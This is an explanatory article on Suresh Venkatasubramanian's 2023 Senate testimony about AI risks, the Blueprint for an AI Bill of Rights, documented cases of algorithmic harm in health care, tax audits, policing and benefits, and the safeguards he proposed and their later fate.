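# Suresh Venkatasubramanian's 2023 Senate testimony on the risks of AI

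## The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the Senate hearing of March 2023

On 8 March 2023 Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a professor of computer science at Brown University, testified on the risks of artificial intelligence before the US Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. He argued that AI systems already in use were harming people and that Congress should write a short list of protections into law. When the chairman asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, he answered that it did not keep him up at night. Less than seven months earlier he had left a post at the White House, where he helped the Office of Science and Technology Policy write the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a set of principles for software that affects people's lives. He spent much of his testimony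 asking Congress to give those principles legal force.

### Career before the hearing

Venkatasubramanian began as a theorist, working on algorithms and computational geometry (efficient ways to compute with points and shapes) at AT&T Labs and then for fifteen years at the University of Utah. According to the University of Illinois' *Suresh Venkatasubramanian*, a short biography from his White House period, he had by that time spent almost a decade on algorithmic fairness, studying whether programs that make decisions about people treat some groups unjustly and how to measure and correct this. His original worry was somewhat broader than bias. In an interview for Brown University's *Brown computer scientist aims to protect people* (2022), he recalled wondering ten years earlier whether people could trust such systems to work as intended, and how the systems would be accountable to the public.

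He also had firsthand experience with the courts. Brown University's *Suresh Venkatasubramanian* lists four years on the board of the American Civil Liberties Union in Utah, and seats on advisory councils for Philadelphia's court district and for New York City's Failure to Appear Tool, which estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date. This experience probably explains why he so often uses pretrial detention as an example.

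In 2021 Venkatasubramanian joined the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, as Assistant Director for Science and Justice. The appointment ended on 15 August 2022 after fifteen months, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown professor Suresh Venkatasubramanian tackles societal impact of computer science* (2022). He was then still planning a new research center at Brown, the Center for Technological Responsibility. By the time of the hearing he was its director, and he introduced himself to the senators in that role.

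### The Blueprint

The office announced in October 2021 that it would develop a bill of rights for a world run partly by AI, and it published the result on 4 October 2022. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), the initiative's architect was Alondra Nelson, the office's deputy director for science and society and a scholar of the social effects of new technology. Venkatasubramanian was one of several co-authors. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer wrote in the launch announcement, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), that automated systems were increasingly watching and ranking people at work, at school, in housing and in banking. During the year of drafting, the office held panels and public listening sessions, issued a formal request for information and took public comments by email. Companies, federal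 agencies and community groups took part.

The drafters needed a way to decide which software the document covered, and they settled on a test with two parts. First, the software must be an "automated system". The Blueprint defines this as any system or process that uses computation to determine outcomes, make or aid decisions, inform policy, collect data or otherwise interact with people. The term is wider than AI. It takes in machine learning, which means building a program by fitting it to data instead of writing its rules by hand, but also ordinary statistics and simple scoring rules. It leaves out only background infrastructure such as web hosting and data storage. Second, the system must have the potential to "meaningfully impact" people in at least one of three areas:

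- civil rights, civil liberties and privacy, including free speech, voting and freedom from unlawful surveillance;
- equal opportunities in education, housing, credit and employment;
- access to critical resources or services, such as healthcare, financial services and government benefits.

Nearly any program that affects a person meets the first part of the test, so coverage usually depends on the second. For that part, the document gives many examples but no threshold, and it does not define "meaningfully". A program that screens tenants is clearly covered. The White House's *Examples of Automated Systems* also lists content moderation tools, licence plate readers and predictive policing. A company with a less obvious case would have had to judge for itself whether its system was covered.

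The document has a technical companion for each of its five principles. These companions take up most of its length and set out what developers and users of a system should do. One expectation under each principle shows the level of detail.

| Principle | What people should be able to count on | One concrete expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Protection from systems that do not work or that cause foreseeable harm | Developers test the system before deployment, in conditions close to real use, and it performs at least as well as the people it would assist or replace |
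| Algorithmic discrimination protections | No unjustified worse treatment because of race, sex, disability or another legally protected trait | Developers search the data for proxies, meaning attributes that closely track a protected trait, and remove them or limit their weight |
| Data privacy | Built-in limits on data collection, and a say in how others use the data | Consent covers one narrow use for a set time, and lapses if the use changes |
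| Notice and explanation | Knowledge that a system is in use, and of how and why it contributed to an outcome | Where the consequences are high, as in criminal justice, organisations use only models whose full behaviour they can explain in advance |
| Human alternatives, consideration and fallback | A way to opt out, where appropriate, and to reach a person who can fix a problem | In sensitive fields such as health and employment, a human considers any adverse or high-risk decision |

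Some of these are demanding. Read strictly, the expectation on explanation would keep much of modern machine learning out of the courtroom, because developers often cannot say in advance how such a model will behave. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy included a case that shows the reason for the principle. A lawyer could not work out why an older client with disabilities had lost home care paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The lawyer learned only in court, from a witness, that the state had adopted a new algorithm to determine eligibility, and without that knowledge the client had little to appeal against.

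This approach is commonly called "rights-based". It protects people according to what a system does to them, regardless of the system's method or sophistication. Venkatasubramanian told Brown University that an Excel file producing a score that keeps someone in jail before trial is as bad as an advanced AI system that does the same. A deep-learning program that improves crop yields seemed to him simply a good thing. He gave a more practical reason to The Brown Daily Herald. Experts disagree about labels, and what one calls linear regression another will call machine learning or AI, so the team chose to write about effects instead of defining technical terms.

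This prevents vendors from escaping the principles by relabelling a product, and keeps the text from going out of date when engineers change their methods. The disadvantage is that a model's capability alone does not create extra duties. The principle on safe systems does cover foreseeable misuse, but the document ties the strength of its measures to the harm, or risk of harm, to people's rights, opportunities and access. A model that could help someone write a computer virus but makes no decisions about people does not fit this scheme well.

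The Blueprint has no legal force. Its opening pages describe it as a non-binding white paper that does not constitute government policy. It creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, and it does not restrict the lawful activities of government agencies, including the police and the intelligence services. Police may also withhold notice of a system to protect their sources and methods. The protections are therefore weakest where the state has the most power over a person, even though some of the document's own examples come from policing and pretrial detention. The Blueprint acknowledges that existing law already required some of the protections and that others would need new legislation.

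In the meantime, the principles depended on persuasion. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a launch-day post, suggested that parents use the framework as a list of questions for school administrators and that workers cite it when asking for better conditions. An employer or a school could decline to answer. Only Congress could change that for private companies nationwide, and Venkatasubramanian asked the senators to do so.

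### The hearing

OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks after the Blueprint came out and a little over three months before the hearing, so senators had had time to try it. But the best-known public warnings about AI had not yet appeared. Two weeks after the hearing, the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction followed in May.

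Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, chaired the hearing. Ron Johnson, a Republican from Wisconsin, stood in as the senior minority member for Rand Paul, who had a conflicting hearing. Before any witness spoke, Peters and Johnson argued about Johnson's wish to call Jordan Peterson, the Canadian psychologist and author, by video link. Their exchange fills several pages of the official record, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Peters said the committee had spent a month asking the Republicans for a witness and had received Peterson's name at eight o'clock on the Friday evening before the Wednesday hearing. He added that witnesses had appeared in person for well over a year, and that staff of both parties interviewed each of them beforehand.

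Johnson did not accept this. He pointed out that he had taken on the role only the previous Thursday and that the room had the equipment for a remote witness. He called the majority's reasons a pretext, speculated that the motive was ideological, and objected to the majority vetting a minority witness. He said this was why no Republicans would attend. Peters offered Peterson a place at a later hearing. The committee returned to the subject later that year, and *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (Adkins, 2023) reported on its session of 8 November.

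The record lists one other Republican, Rick Scott of Florida, as present, but he asked no questions. The questions came from five Democrats (Peters, Richard Blumenthal, Maggie Hassan, Alex Padilla and Jacky Rosen) and from Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona, an independent who had left the Democratic Party three months earlier. As a result, nobody asked Venkatasubramanian what his safeguards would cost or whether existing law might already be enough. Sinema came closest when she raised competition with China, but she invited the witnesses to agree that American values were an asset in that competition, and Venkatasubramanian agreed.

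The boycott may also have deprived him of an ally. Johnson read aloud parts of Peterson's written statement, in which Peterson mainly warned about surveillance, with cameras, digital records and AI combining into a tyranny. Peterson wanted to ban the cameras and never give machines the authority to punish people or limit their economic activity. These proposals go further than the Blueprint, which would limit continuous surveillance and put a human alongside the machine.

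Alexandra Reeve Givens, president of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that works on civil rights online, spoke first, mainly about hiring. In written testimony, Givens (2023) described a résumé screener that gave higher scores to candidates who were named Jared and mentioned lacrosse, and an automated interview that rated a researcher a 73% match for an English-language job even though she answered in German. She also cited Michigan's unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, which wrongly classified up to 40,000 people's claims as fraudulent. The state garnished wages and seized money from bank accounts, some people went bankrupt, and Michigan later paid the victims millions of dollars. Givens stressed that a faulty system repeats its mistake at scale, often across several companies that bought the same product, and that the buyers lose out too.

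Venkatasubramanian then explained why such systems are hard to check. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. A machine-learning system takes in data and produces a second program, which scores the loan application or matches the face. He called such systems "algorithms for making algorithms" and concluded that nobody knows for sure whether they work, how they work, or why they produce a given output. This conflates two questions, because a test can show whether a system works without showing why, and his own proposals, which list testing first, rely on that. The written version, Venkatasubramanian (2023), adds that many products sold as AI use decades-old statistical techniques, now applied to far more data. It also repeats several of the Blueprint's case descriptions almost word for word.

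Jason Matheny, president of the policy research institution RAND and a former White House official for technology and national security, warned the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs about different risks: new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and the design of pathogens more destructive than those in nature. He said that language models can write computer code as well as English, so many more people might become able to mount attacks that only governments could mount in 2023. One of his eight recommendations was that the government identify the high-performance hardware behind AI as critical infrastructure, and consider rules for tracking where it goes and what its owners use it for. Such a rule would apply because of how much computing power someone holds, even before any system has made a decision about anyone, whereas the Blueprint applies because of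 how a system could affect people.

In his last question, Peters asked all three witnesses what risks AGI posed and how likely it was in the near future. He said that in the past, people had been excited by a new technology, let it develop, and turned to regulation once the bad consequences appeared. He worried that AI was moving too fast for Congress to do that again.

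## His evidence that AI systems were already harming people

When Peters asked about AGI, Venkatasubramanian turned back to systems already in use, whose failures he had described throughout the hearing. He argued generally that machine learning fails in ways nobody can see, and he gave a series of cases. The cases are mostly stronger than the general argument, though some support a different conclusion from the one he drew.

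### The argument from opacity

Venkatasubramanian used the phrase "algorithms for making algorithms" to introduce an argument. He reasoned that if nobody knows how the resulting program works, nobody knows when it will fail, and people may not notice when it does. He concluded that developers must test such systems and open them to scrutiny.

When Peters asked him to explain the risk, he gave the example of a program that reads tissue scans for cancer. If the program misses a cancer, the disease goes untreated, and if it wrongly finds one, the patient goes through harmful treatment for nothing. "We would not be able to tell the difference," he told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.

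That seems too strong for this example. A hospital can run the program on old scans from patients whose diagnosis it now knows, and count both kinds of error. It can't use the count to predict which of next week's patients the program will misread, and the count may not hold at a hospital with different patients. But the hospital could use it to judge whether the program is good enough to use.

The argument works better for decisions whose mistakes are hard to see. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court, and an employer never sees the work of an applicant it rejected. Outcomes are visible only for the people the system selected, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Such errors can go unnoticed for years, whether the decision came from a neural network or a points score on paper.

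### Health care and tax audits

The best-documented cases in the written testimony concern health care and tax. Venkatasubramanian attributed both failures to faulty data, but researchers with access to the underlying records traced much of the problem in each case to what the designers had built the system to find.

The health-care case comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 paper by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. They studied a commercial algorithm that scores patients so that health systems can offer the neediest ones extra nursing and appointments. They compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital between 2013 and 2015 with the patients' later health records. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for this extra care. Black patients at that threshold had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions,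 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 among White patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm did not use race. It predicted medical costs accurately, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they faced more barriers to getting care. Even a perfect forecast of spending would therefore have understated how ill they were. "Faulty data" is a loose description of this problem, because the spending records were sound and the mistake was to treat spending as a measure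 of need.

Review by doctors did little to correct the bias. Doctors could consider any patient above the 55th percentile, and the group they enrolled was 19.2% Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. This weakens the case for relying on human oversight as the main protection. Changing what the algorithm predicted worked much better. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

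In the tax case, Venkatasubramanian said that a system had led the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to audit Black taxpayers more often than others "for no apparent reason". He cited a newspaper report. The University of Chicago Law School's *Jacob Goldin, Arun Ramesh, Colleagues Conduct Study Finding Algorithmic Discrimination* reproduces the report's opening, which did say that the findings suggested no valid reason. The researchers examined the causes in more detail.

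*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly from tax year 2014. The IRS does not record race, so the paper inferred it from names and neighbourhoods. It estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low and moderate incomes. Fortune (2024) reported that Black taxpayers accounted for 21% of claims for this credit and 43% of the audits concerning it.

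To find out why, the researchers needed to know what audits would have uncovered among people the IRS had not audited. They avoided this selective labels problem by using nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to simulate different selection rules. A rule that targeted overclaimed credits, as the agency's main programme did, selected Black claimants more often than other claimants. A rule that targeted the largest total underpayment selected them less often, because the biggest underpayers tended to be non-Black people who had hidden business income. Audits under this second rule would cost more each but uncover more unpaid tax.

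The audit disparity resulted largely from a policy choice, though faulty data also contributed. According to the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), the IRS more often lacked the family records it needed to confirm a child's relationship to a taxpayer when the taxpayer was Black, and some of its models were out of date.

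IRS commissioner Werfel (2023) told Congress that the agency's internal work had confirmed the general finding and that it would substantially reduce mail audits of people claiming such credits. This should narrow the overall gap even if the selection of claimants remains just as skewed, because GAO, Congress's audit office, cites an academic estimate that audits of this credit account for 78% of the disparity.

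The IRS also changed how it selects claimants for audit. In *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), the Treasury's inspector general for tax reported a new scoring model and two pilot schemes. Both pilots use machine learning, which the IRS hopes will find errors better and reduce the disparity. As of May 2025, the IRS had no results to report and had not set a measurable goal for success.

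### Bias in training data

Peters asked how bias gets into AI systems. Venkatasubramanian adapted an old saying about computers, "garbage in, garbage out", to "bias in, bias out". His example was a company that trained a system on its own hiring history, which favoured men. The system learned to reject applicants whose résumés suggested they were women, for example by listing a degree from Smith College, a women's college, even when the résumés did not mention sex.

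Venkatasubramanian said that adding more data with the same biases would not help and could make matters worse. He recommended checking where the data came from, using training methods that reduce bias, and monitoring the results once the system is in use. He did not expect these steps to remove all of the bias.

The health-care study supports him, since the bias was still there in a dataset of 3.7 million patients. But more data can help when it supplies what was missing, as Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* points out. For example, according to TIGTA, the IRS worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing parental records. This greatly reduced the gaps for mothers, but many fathers' records are still missing, more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for White ones.

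He also said that machine learning will almost certainly amplify a hidden bias. That is harder to establish in general, but the tax study offers some support. Black claimants overclaimed credits more often on average, but not by enough to explain the full difference in audit rates.

### Delivery vans and online exams

Two further cases rest on thinner evidence. In one, Amazon put AI cameras in delivery vans to rate how safely people drove, and the system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, which lost some of them bonuses. Venkatasubramanian took this from a 2021 press report and used it as an example of an algorithm misinterpreting its input. The failure is believable, but he gave no error rate, so it is hard to judge whether the cameras were usually wrong or only occasionally wrong across a very large fleet.

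The other case concerns software that watches people taking exams at home. He used it to show what happens when developers build a system with data from one group and customers apply it to another. In 2020 the National Disabled Law Students Association raised concerns that such software would flag disabled candidates as suspicious more often, because they might need longer breaks, screen readers or dictation software. The mechanism is plausible, but the association was warning about what the software was likely to do, and Venkatasubramanian gave no count of candidates it had wrongly flagged.

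### The feedback loop in predictive policing

Venkatasubramanian also told the senators that AI systems fail when their outputs become their inputs. In his written testimony, he gave the example of an algorithm that repeatedly sent police to neighbourhoods they already visited, even where those neighbourhoods did not have the most crime. He cited a 2021 investigation by The Markup, a news site, and a 2016 paper by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. Lum and Isaac simulated what would happen if Oakland used PredPol, a commercial product, by running the method behind it on drug-crime records from the city.

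*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), which he co-wrote but did not cite, explains the mechanism more exactly. In its model, one officer covers two districts, A and B, and an urn of coloured balls stands for the police records. Each day someone draws a ball and puts it back. The officer goes to A if the ball is red and to B if it is black. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains one more ball of that colour.

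Suppose the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, and the two districts have equal crime. The officer goes to A on 60% of days, so 60% of new records also come from A. After one more record, the expected number of red balls is 60.6 out of 101, which is still 60%, so the split does not tend to move back towards 50:50. The share in a single run can drift either way before it settles at a value drawn at random from a Beta(60, 40) distribution. The average final share is 60%, and about 95% of runs end between 50% and 70%.

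Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. The chance that the next record comes from A is

(60 × 0.10) / (60 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.11) = 57.7%.

This is below 60%, so A's share tends to shrink. As it shrinks, B gets more visits and therefore more records, and there is no balance point where this stops. In the long run B gets every patrol, although it has only 52.4% of the crime. The table gives the long-run results for this and three other versions of the model, all starting from 60:40.

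| Source of the records | Chance of finding crime in A and B | A's share of crime | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols only | Equal | 50% | 60% on average |
| Patrols only | 10% and 11% | 47.6% | 0% |
| Patrols and residents' reports, weighted equally | 10% and 11% | 47.6% | 46.4% |
| Patrols only, with the correction described below | 10% and 11% | 47.6% | 47.6% |

With a gap this small, B would on average match A's share of patrols only after about 6,900 recorded crimes, and would need more than a hundred trillion to reach 90% of patrols. Until B caught up, A would keep most of the patrols despite having less crime, which is the situation Venkatasubramanian described to the senators. The shift happens faster when the gap is larger or old records are dropped sooner. Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with crime estimates for two Oakland districts, giving each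 record a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Within 1,000 simulated days, all patrols were going to the district with more crime, although it had only 56.7% of the two districts' estimated crime.

Residents' reports greatly weaken the loop in the example above, because people can call the police from places where no officer is on patrol. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, which the researchers themselves doubted. Their correction is to discard some of the crimes that patrols find. If police spend 90% of their time in A, the department drops 90% of the crimes they discover there, and 10% of those they discover in B, before updating the system.

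In the model, a deployment is correct when patrols match each district's share of crime. A police chief who only wanted to find as many crimes as possible would send everyone to district B anyway. But the records would mislead a chief who used them to learn where crime happens, and would do so more the longer the department relied on them.

### Idaho's benefits system

As an example of opacity, Venkatasubramanian cited Idaho's Medicaid programme for adults with developmental disabilities, which used a "budget tool" to work out how much each person could spend on care. He said the system's criteria changed invisibly and people lost benefits through data-entry errors and other flaws, which were discovered only after someone demanded an explanation.

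The resulting lawsuit dates from January 2012, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. A federal court agreed with the claimants that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", as quoted in the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. In a settlement the court approved in January 2017, the state promised to build a new budget tool that met constitutional standards, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025).

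Idaho planned to introduce the replacement in June 2022, until the claimants' lawyers raised new concerns that spring, according to a paper from the Idaho Legislature (2026). A second dispute was over the manual for the commercial assessment behind the budgets, which its publisher did not want claimants to see. A judge told the state to disclose the manual to people appealing their budgets or find another vendor, as Lutz (2023) reported in *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*. In a passage quoted by the ACLU of Idaho, the judge wrote that withholding the manual even during an appeal "defies logic". In September 2025, more than thirteen years after the lawsuit began, the state was still choosing a new assessment, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

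This case strongly supports disclosure but does little to support his claim about machine learning, because the claimants were fighting for a manual that a person could have read. A company's policy, and the state's willingness to go along with it, kept the manual from them.

### Inferring emotion from faces

Peters also asked about software that purportedly reads people's emotions from their faces. The field is called affective computing, which the official transcript misprints as "effective computing". Venkatasubramanian said that no underlying science supports inferring someone's internal state from their expression or the way they walk, and that most claims to do so are "completely bogus".

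Research supports the idea somewhat more than he did. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence on faces in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But expressions vary a great deal between cultures and situations, and even between people in the same situation. One expression can also go with several emotions, and someone who scowls might be angry, concentrating or reacting to a bad joke.

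"No basis" is therefore an overstatement, because facial expressions and feelings are statistically linked. But the link is too weak to tell an employer what a particular applicant feels during an interview, so his scepticism about products that promise this seems justified.

### Whether AI is oversold

Venkatasubramanian connected these failures to a broader claim that AI does not live up to its reputation. He quoted Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, who had said in 2019 that much of what companies sell as AI is "snake oil". He also quoted Deb Raji and three co-authors, who wrote in a 2022 paper that "Deployed AI systems often do not work". They supported this with case studies, which are good evidence of the different ways systems fail but cannot establish how often systems fail.

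Narayanan's criticism was also narrower than the quotation suggests. In his talk, he listed medical diagnosis from scans among the areas of genuine progress, and he was most critical of attempts to predict social outcomes, such as who will commit a crime or do well in a job. The cancer scan example at the hearing therefore comes from a part of AI that he had largely exempted from his criticism.

The claim no longer holds up well as a judgement on AI in general. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

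It is much less clear that this progress makes predictions about individuals more reliable. Unlike a client, who can inspect and reject a finished freelance project, a defendant held in jail cannot show that the forecast was wrong. A more capable model trained to predict medical costs would do so more precisely but still understate the needs of Black patients. No model can recover a custody arrangement that nobody recorded. Better models may help, as the IRS hopes, where the information exists and the model is trained to predict the right thing, but this has to be shown for each use.

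When Senator Hassan asked about AI in the workplace, Venkatasubramanian said he believed that "overpromising" also displaces workers. Vendors, he said, claim that a system can replace workers, but it then causes more problems than it solves. He argued that with proper governance, employers would need more workers to supervise these systems.

Overpromising probably still explains some layoffs. An agent that matches a professional on 41.3% of projects falls short on most, so an employer who expected a full replacement would often be disappointed. The business results are also modest so far. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. But the same agent can do a large part of some freelancers' work, so an employer can now cut jobs because the system works, and overpromising can no longer be the whole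 explanation, if it ever was. He may still be right that supervision will create new work, but neither the freelance results nor the profit figures can show whether that work will replace the jobs lost.

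## The safeguards he asked Congress to enact, and what became of them

Venkatasubramanian wanted Congress to write several safeguards into law, including human supervision, which he expected to create jobs. The Biden and Trump administrations have since applied most of them to federal agencies in some form, and Colorado has enacted a few. His main demand was that Congress extend them to private companies, which it had not done as of December 2026.

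### The six safeguards

Venkatasubramanian (2023), in *Hearing on AI*, his written testimony, listed six ideas that he found at the core of three existing frameworks: the Blueprint, a 2021 accountability framework from GAO, and the risk management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published that January. He asked for:

1. rigorous, independent testing of a system's safety, effectiveness and discriminatory effects, both before deployment and for as long as it is in use;
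2. clear responsibility for overseeing any system that affects people;
3. a statement of the harms and risks in the setting where the system will run, with a plan to reduce them;
4. notice that an algorithm is in use, and an explanation of individual decisions;
5. a human alternative wherever reasonable, and a person to turn to when the system fails;
6. mandatory reporting on all of the above.

He illustrated the fifth safeguard with a recent failure. People claiming government benefits had to prove their identity through a private company's system, which relied partly on facial recognition. The system failed especially often for people with darker skin. Claimants had no other way to prove their identity, and they often spent hours on hold before they reached a human operator.

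The list rearranges the Blueprint's five principles. It makes oversight and reporting separate items, while the Blueprint treats them as expectations under its principles. Algorithmic discrimination, a separate principle in the Blueprint, becomes one of the things to test for, and privacy is missing. When he spoke to the senators, he restored both, saying that a system should not discriminate and should be "limited and careful" in its use of personal data. But he also replaced the human alternative with human supervision, which is weaker for the person affected. A supervisor may never look at their case, and the doctors in the health-care study corrected little of the algorithm's bias even when they did review patients.

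He did not specify in either version how well a system must perform, what penalty a company would face, or whether the people it harmed could sue. Legislators would have had to decide all of this, and much of the cost to companies would have depended on their decisions.

His main demand was that Congress regulate private as well as government uses of AI that had "people-facing impact." The four existing AI laws he mentioned dealt mostly with research and the government's own use of the technology. Neither those laws nor executive orders, which direct federal agencies, do much about a landlord who uses AI to screen tenants or an employer who uses it to rank applicants. He gave another reason to prefer legislation later in 2023, when he told an interviewer that an executive order was the most his White House office could have produced, and that the next administration could have overturned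 it. He hoped that legislators would borrow parts of the Blueprint instead.

### How an agency should buy an AI system

Peters asked him what a truly accountable AI system would look like inside a federal agency. According to his answer in the record of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, the agency would start well before the purchase by consulting advocates, community groups and others to make sure the system would benefit the people it affects. It would then write a strict specification for one task, so that nobody repurposes the product later. Before the agency buys, the vendor would have to show that the product works for that task and, where appropriate, explain what it has done to reduce disparities between groups. The agency would not hand over people's data. If the vendor needed some for development, it would get access only in a tightly controlled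 environment.

Once the system is running, agency staff who know the field supervise it, because they can tell when an output looks wrong. The agency regularly re-evaluates it in case changes in the data have altered its behaviour. The vendor must also supply tools that explain what the algorithm does.

Such conditions might have helped in Idaho, where the publisher of a commercial assessment did not want benefits claimants to see its manual. An agency has the most leverage over a vendor before it signs a contract, so the state could have made disclosure a condition of the purchase. But Venkatasubramanian did not say whether the people affected could use the vendor's explanations or only the agency could.

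He also took for granted that the agency needed an AI system. Rayid Ghani, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, addressed this at a later Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee hearing, *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2024). He said agencies often start procurement without defining their problem or asking whether AI is the right tool. Consulting the public is much less useful if the agency has already decided to buy a system.

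At that hearing, Peters said that commercial vendors supplied over half of the AI tools in federal agencies. Purchasing rules could thus influence the private market too. Matheny had argued in March that companies required to meet federal standards would find it sensible to bring all their systems up to those standards. This seems plausible for a chatbot that a company sells to everyone, but less so for tenant-screening software, whose customers are landlords.

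### Who would enforce the rules

Peters then asked which body should hold agencies accountable if Congress required all these practices. For companies, Venkatasubramanian chose the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and said it would need more resources. For government, he chose the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies on the president's behalf, together with the National AI Office that Congress had created. He said the Department of Health and Human Services was already doing well, partly because of its inventory of AI uses.

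He also wanted Congress to have more expertise of its own. He told Senator Rosen that Congress should bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised legislators on technical subjects until they stopped funding it in 1995.

The weak point was his choice of OMB and the National AI Office to handle the safeguards for government. Both answer to the president, so a new president can change any safeguard that exists only in their guidance, as happened within two years.

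### The objection from R Street, and his reply

With almost all the Republicans absent, the main argument against new rules came in writing, in Thierer's (2023) *Statement for the Record on “Artificial Intelligence”* for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government. Thierer attributed America's lead in computing largely to the freedom to innovate without first asking permission, and noted that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital technology companies were American. He argued that Europe had regulated itself out of the competition. The figures show that America leads, but they don't establish the cause, and Thierer also credited universities, immigration, foreign investment and flexible negotiation between government and industry.

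He recommended that regulators judge an AI system by what it does instead of how it works inside, and that they use existing law before adding to it. He argued that requiring developers to make AI "perfectly transparent or explainable" before launch would hold back innovation through delays and paperwork.

Venkatasubramanian had not asked for perfect transparency, although the Blueprint comes close to asking for it in criminal justice. Testing is itself a way to judge what a system does, and both men also valued NIST's framework. They differed mainly over whether a developer should have to show that a system works before it affects anyone.

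Thierer was right that much existing law already applied. An employer that rejects women because of their sex breaks the law whether or not it uses software to do so. But Givens had pointed out that people often do not know that a program assessed them, and without knowing this they will struggle to bring a claim. Requiring notice would make existing law more useful, so there is a good case for it even on Thierer's terms. Mandatory independent testing is harder to defend in this way, because it burdens developers even when their product is fine.

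Venkatasubramanian answered this kind of objection on 24 October 2023 at one of the AI Insight Forums, a series of closed meetings that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer organised. In *The AI Insight Forum on Innovation* (Venkatasubramanian, 2023), he called the supposed conflict between equity and innovation "a false choice". He said that methods for detecting bias also help developers build systems that work well for groups nobody had thought to protect. Scientists had also used techniques for explaining AI predictions to make discoveries in cosmology and chemistry. These examples show that research on the safeguards can have other benefits, but not that companies required to comply with them will be better off overall.

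His better argument concerned incentives. Executives had repeatedly told him that they were waiting to see what Washington would do, because a company that adopted careful practices early could lose out to competitors that did not. If testing would cost each of two rivals $1 million and only one tests, that company is at a disadvantage. A law requiring both to test would remove the disadvantage, but each would still be $1 million poorer. The expense would also be harder for a small company to afford than for a large one, and a foreign rival that sells only abroad would avoid it.

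He said companies should show their work to an independent authority rather than simply evaluate themselves. Makers of cars, planes and drugs already do this, he said, without losing their trade secrets.

### What reached federal agencies

At the end of the March hearing, Peters told the witnesses that their testimony would help inform the committee's legislation. The committee held further AI hearings in May, September and November 2023. By November, Peters had introduced two bills, one to train all federal managers in AI and another to give every agency a chief AI officer. In 2024 he and Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, introduced the PREPARED for AI Act, which would have required agencies to assess the risks of an AI system before buying it. None of the three bills had become law when that Congress ended in January 2025.

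These bills resemble Venkatasubramanian's advice, especially on responsibility and procurement, but they may not have come from it. In the previous Congress, before the hearing, Peters had secured a law to train procurement officials, and Ghani gave him much the same advice on procurement as Venkatasubramanian did.

The Blueprint's influence is easier to establish. On 30 October 2023, six days after the Insight Forum, President Biden signed a broad order on AI, Executive Order 14110. It instructed OMB to set minimum practices for government systems that affect people's rights or safety, and described several of them as derived from the Blueprint and the NIST framework. The Blueprint, which Venkatasubramanian had helped write in the White House, is therefore the only demonstrable way he shaped federal policy.

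OMB issued the practices in memo M-24-10 in March 2024. Agencies had to stop using any AI system that did not follow them by 1 December, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. National security systems were exempt.

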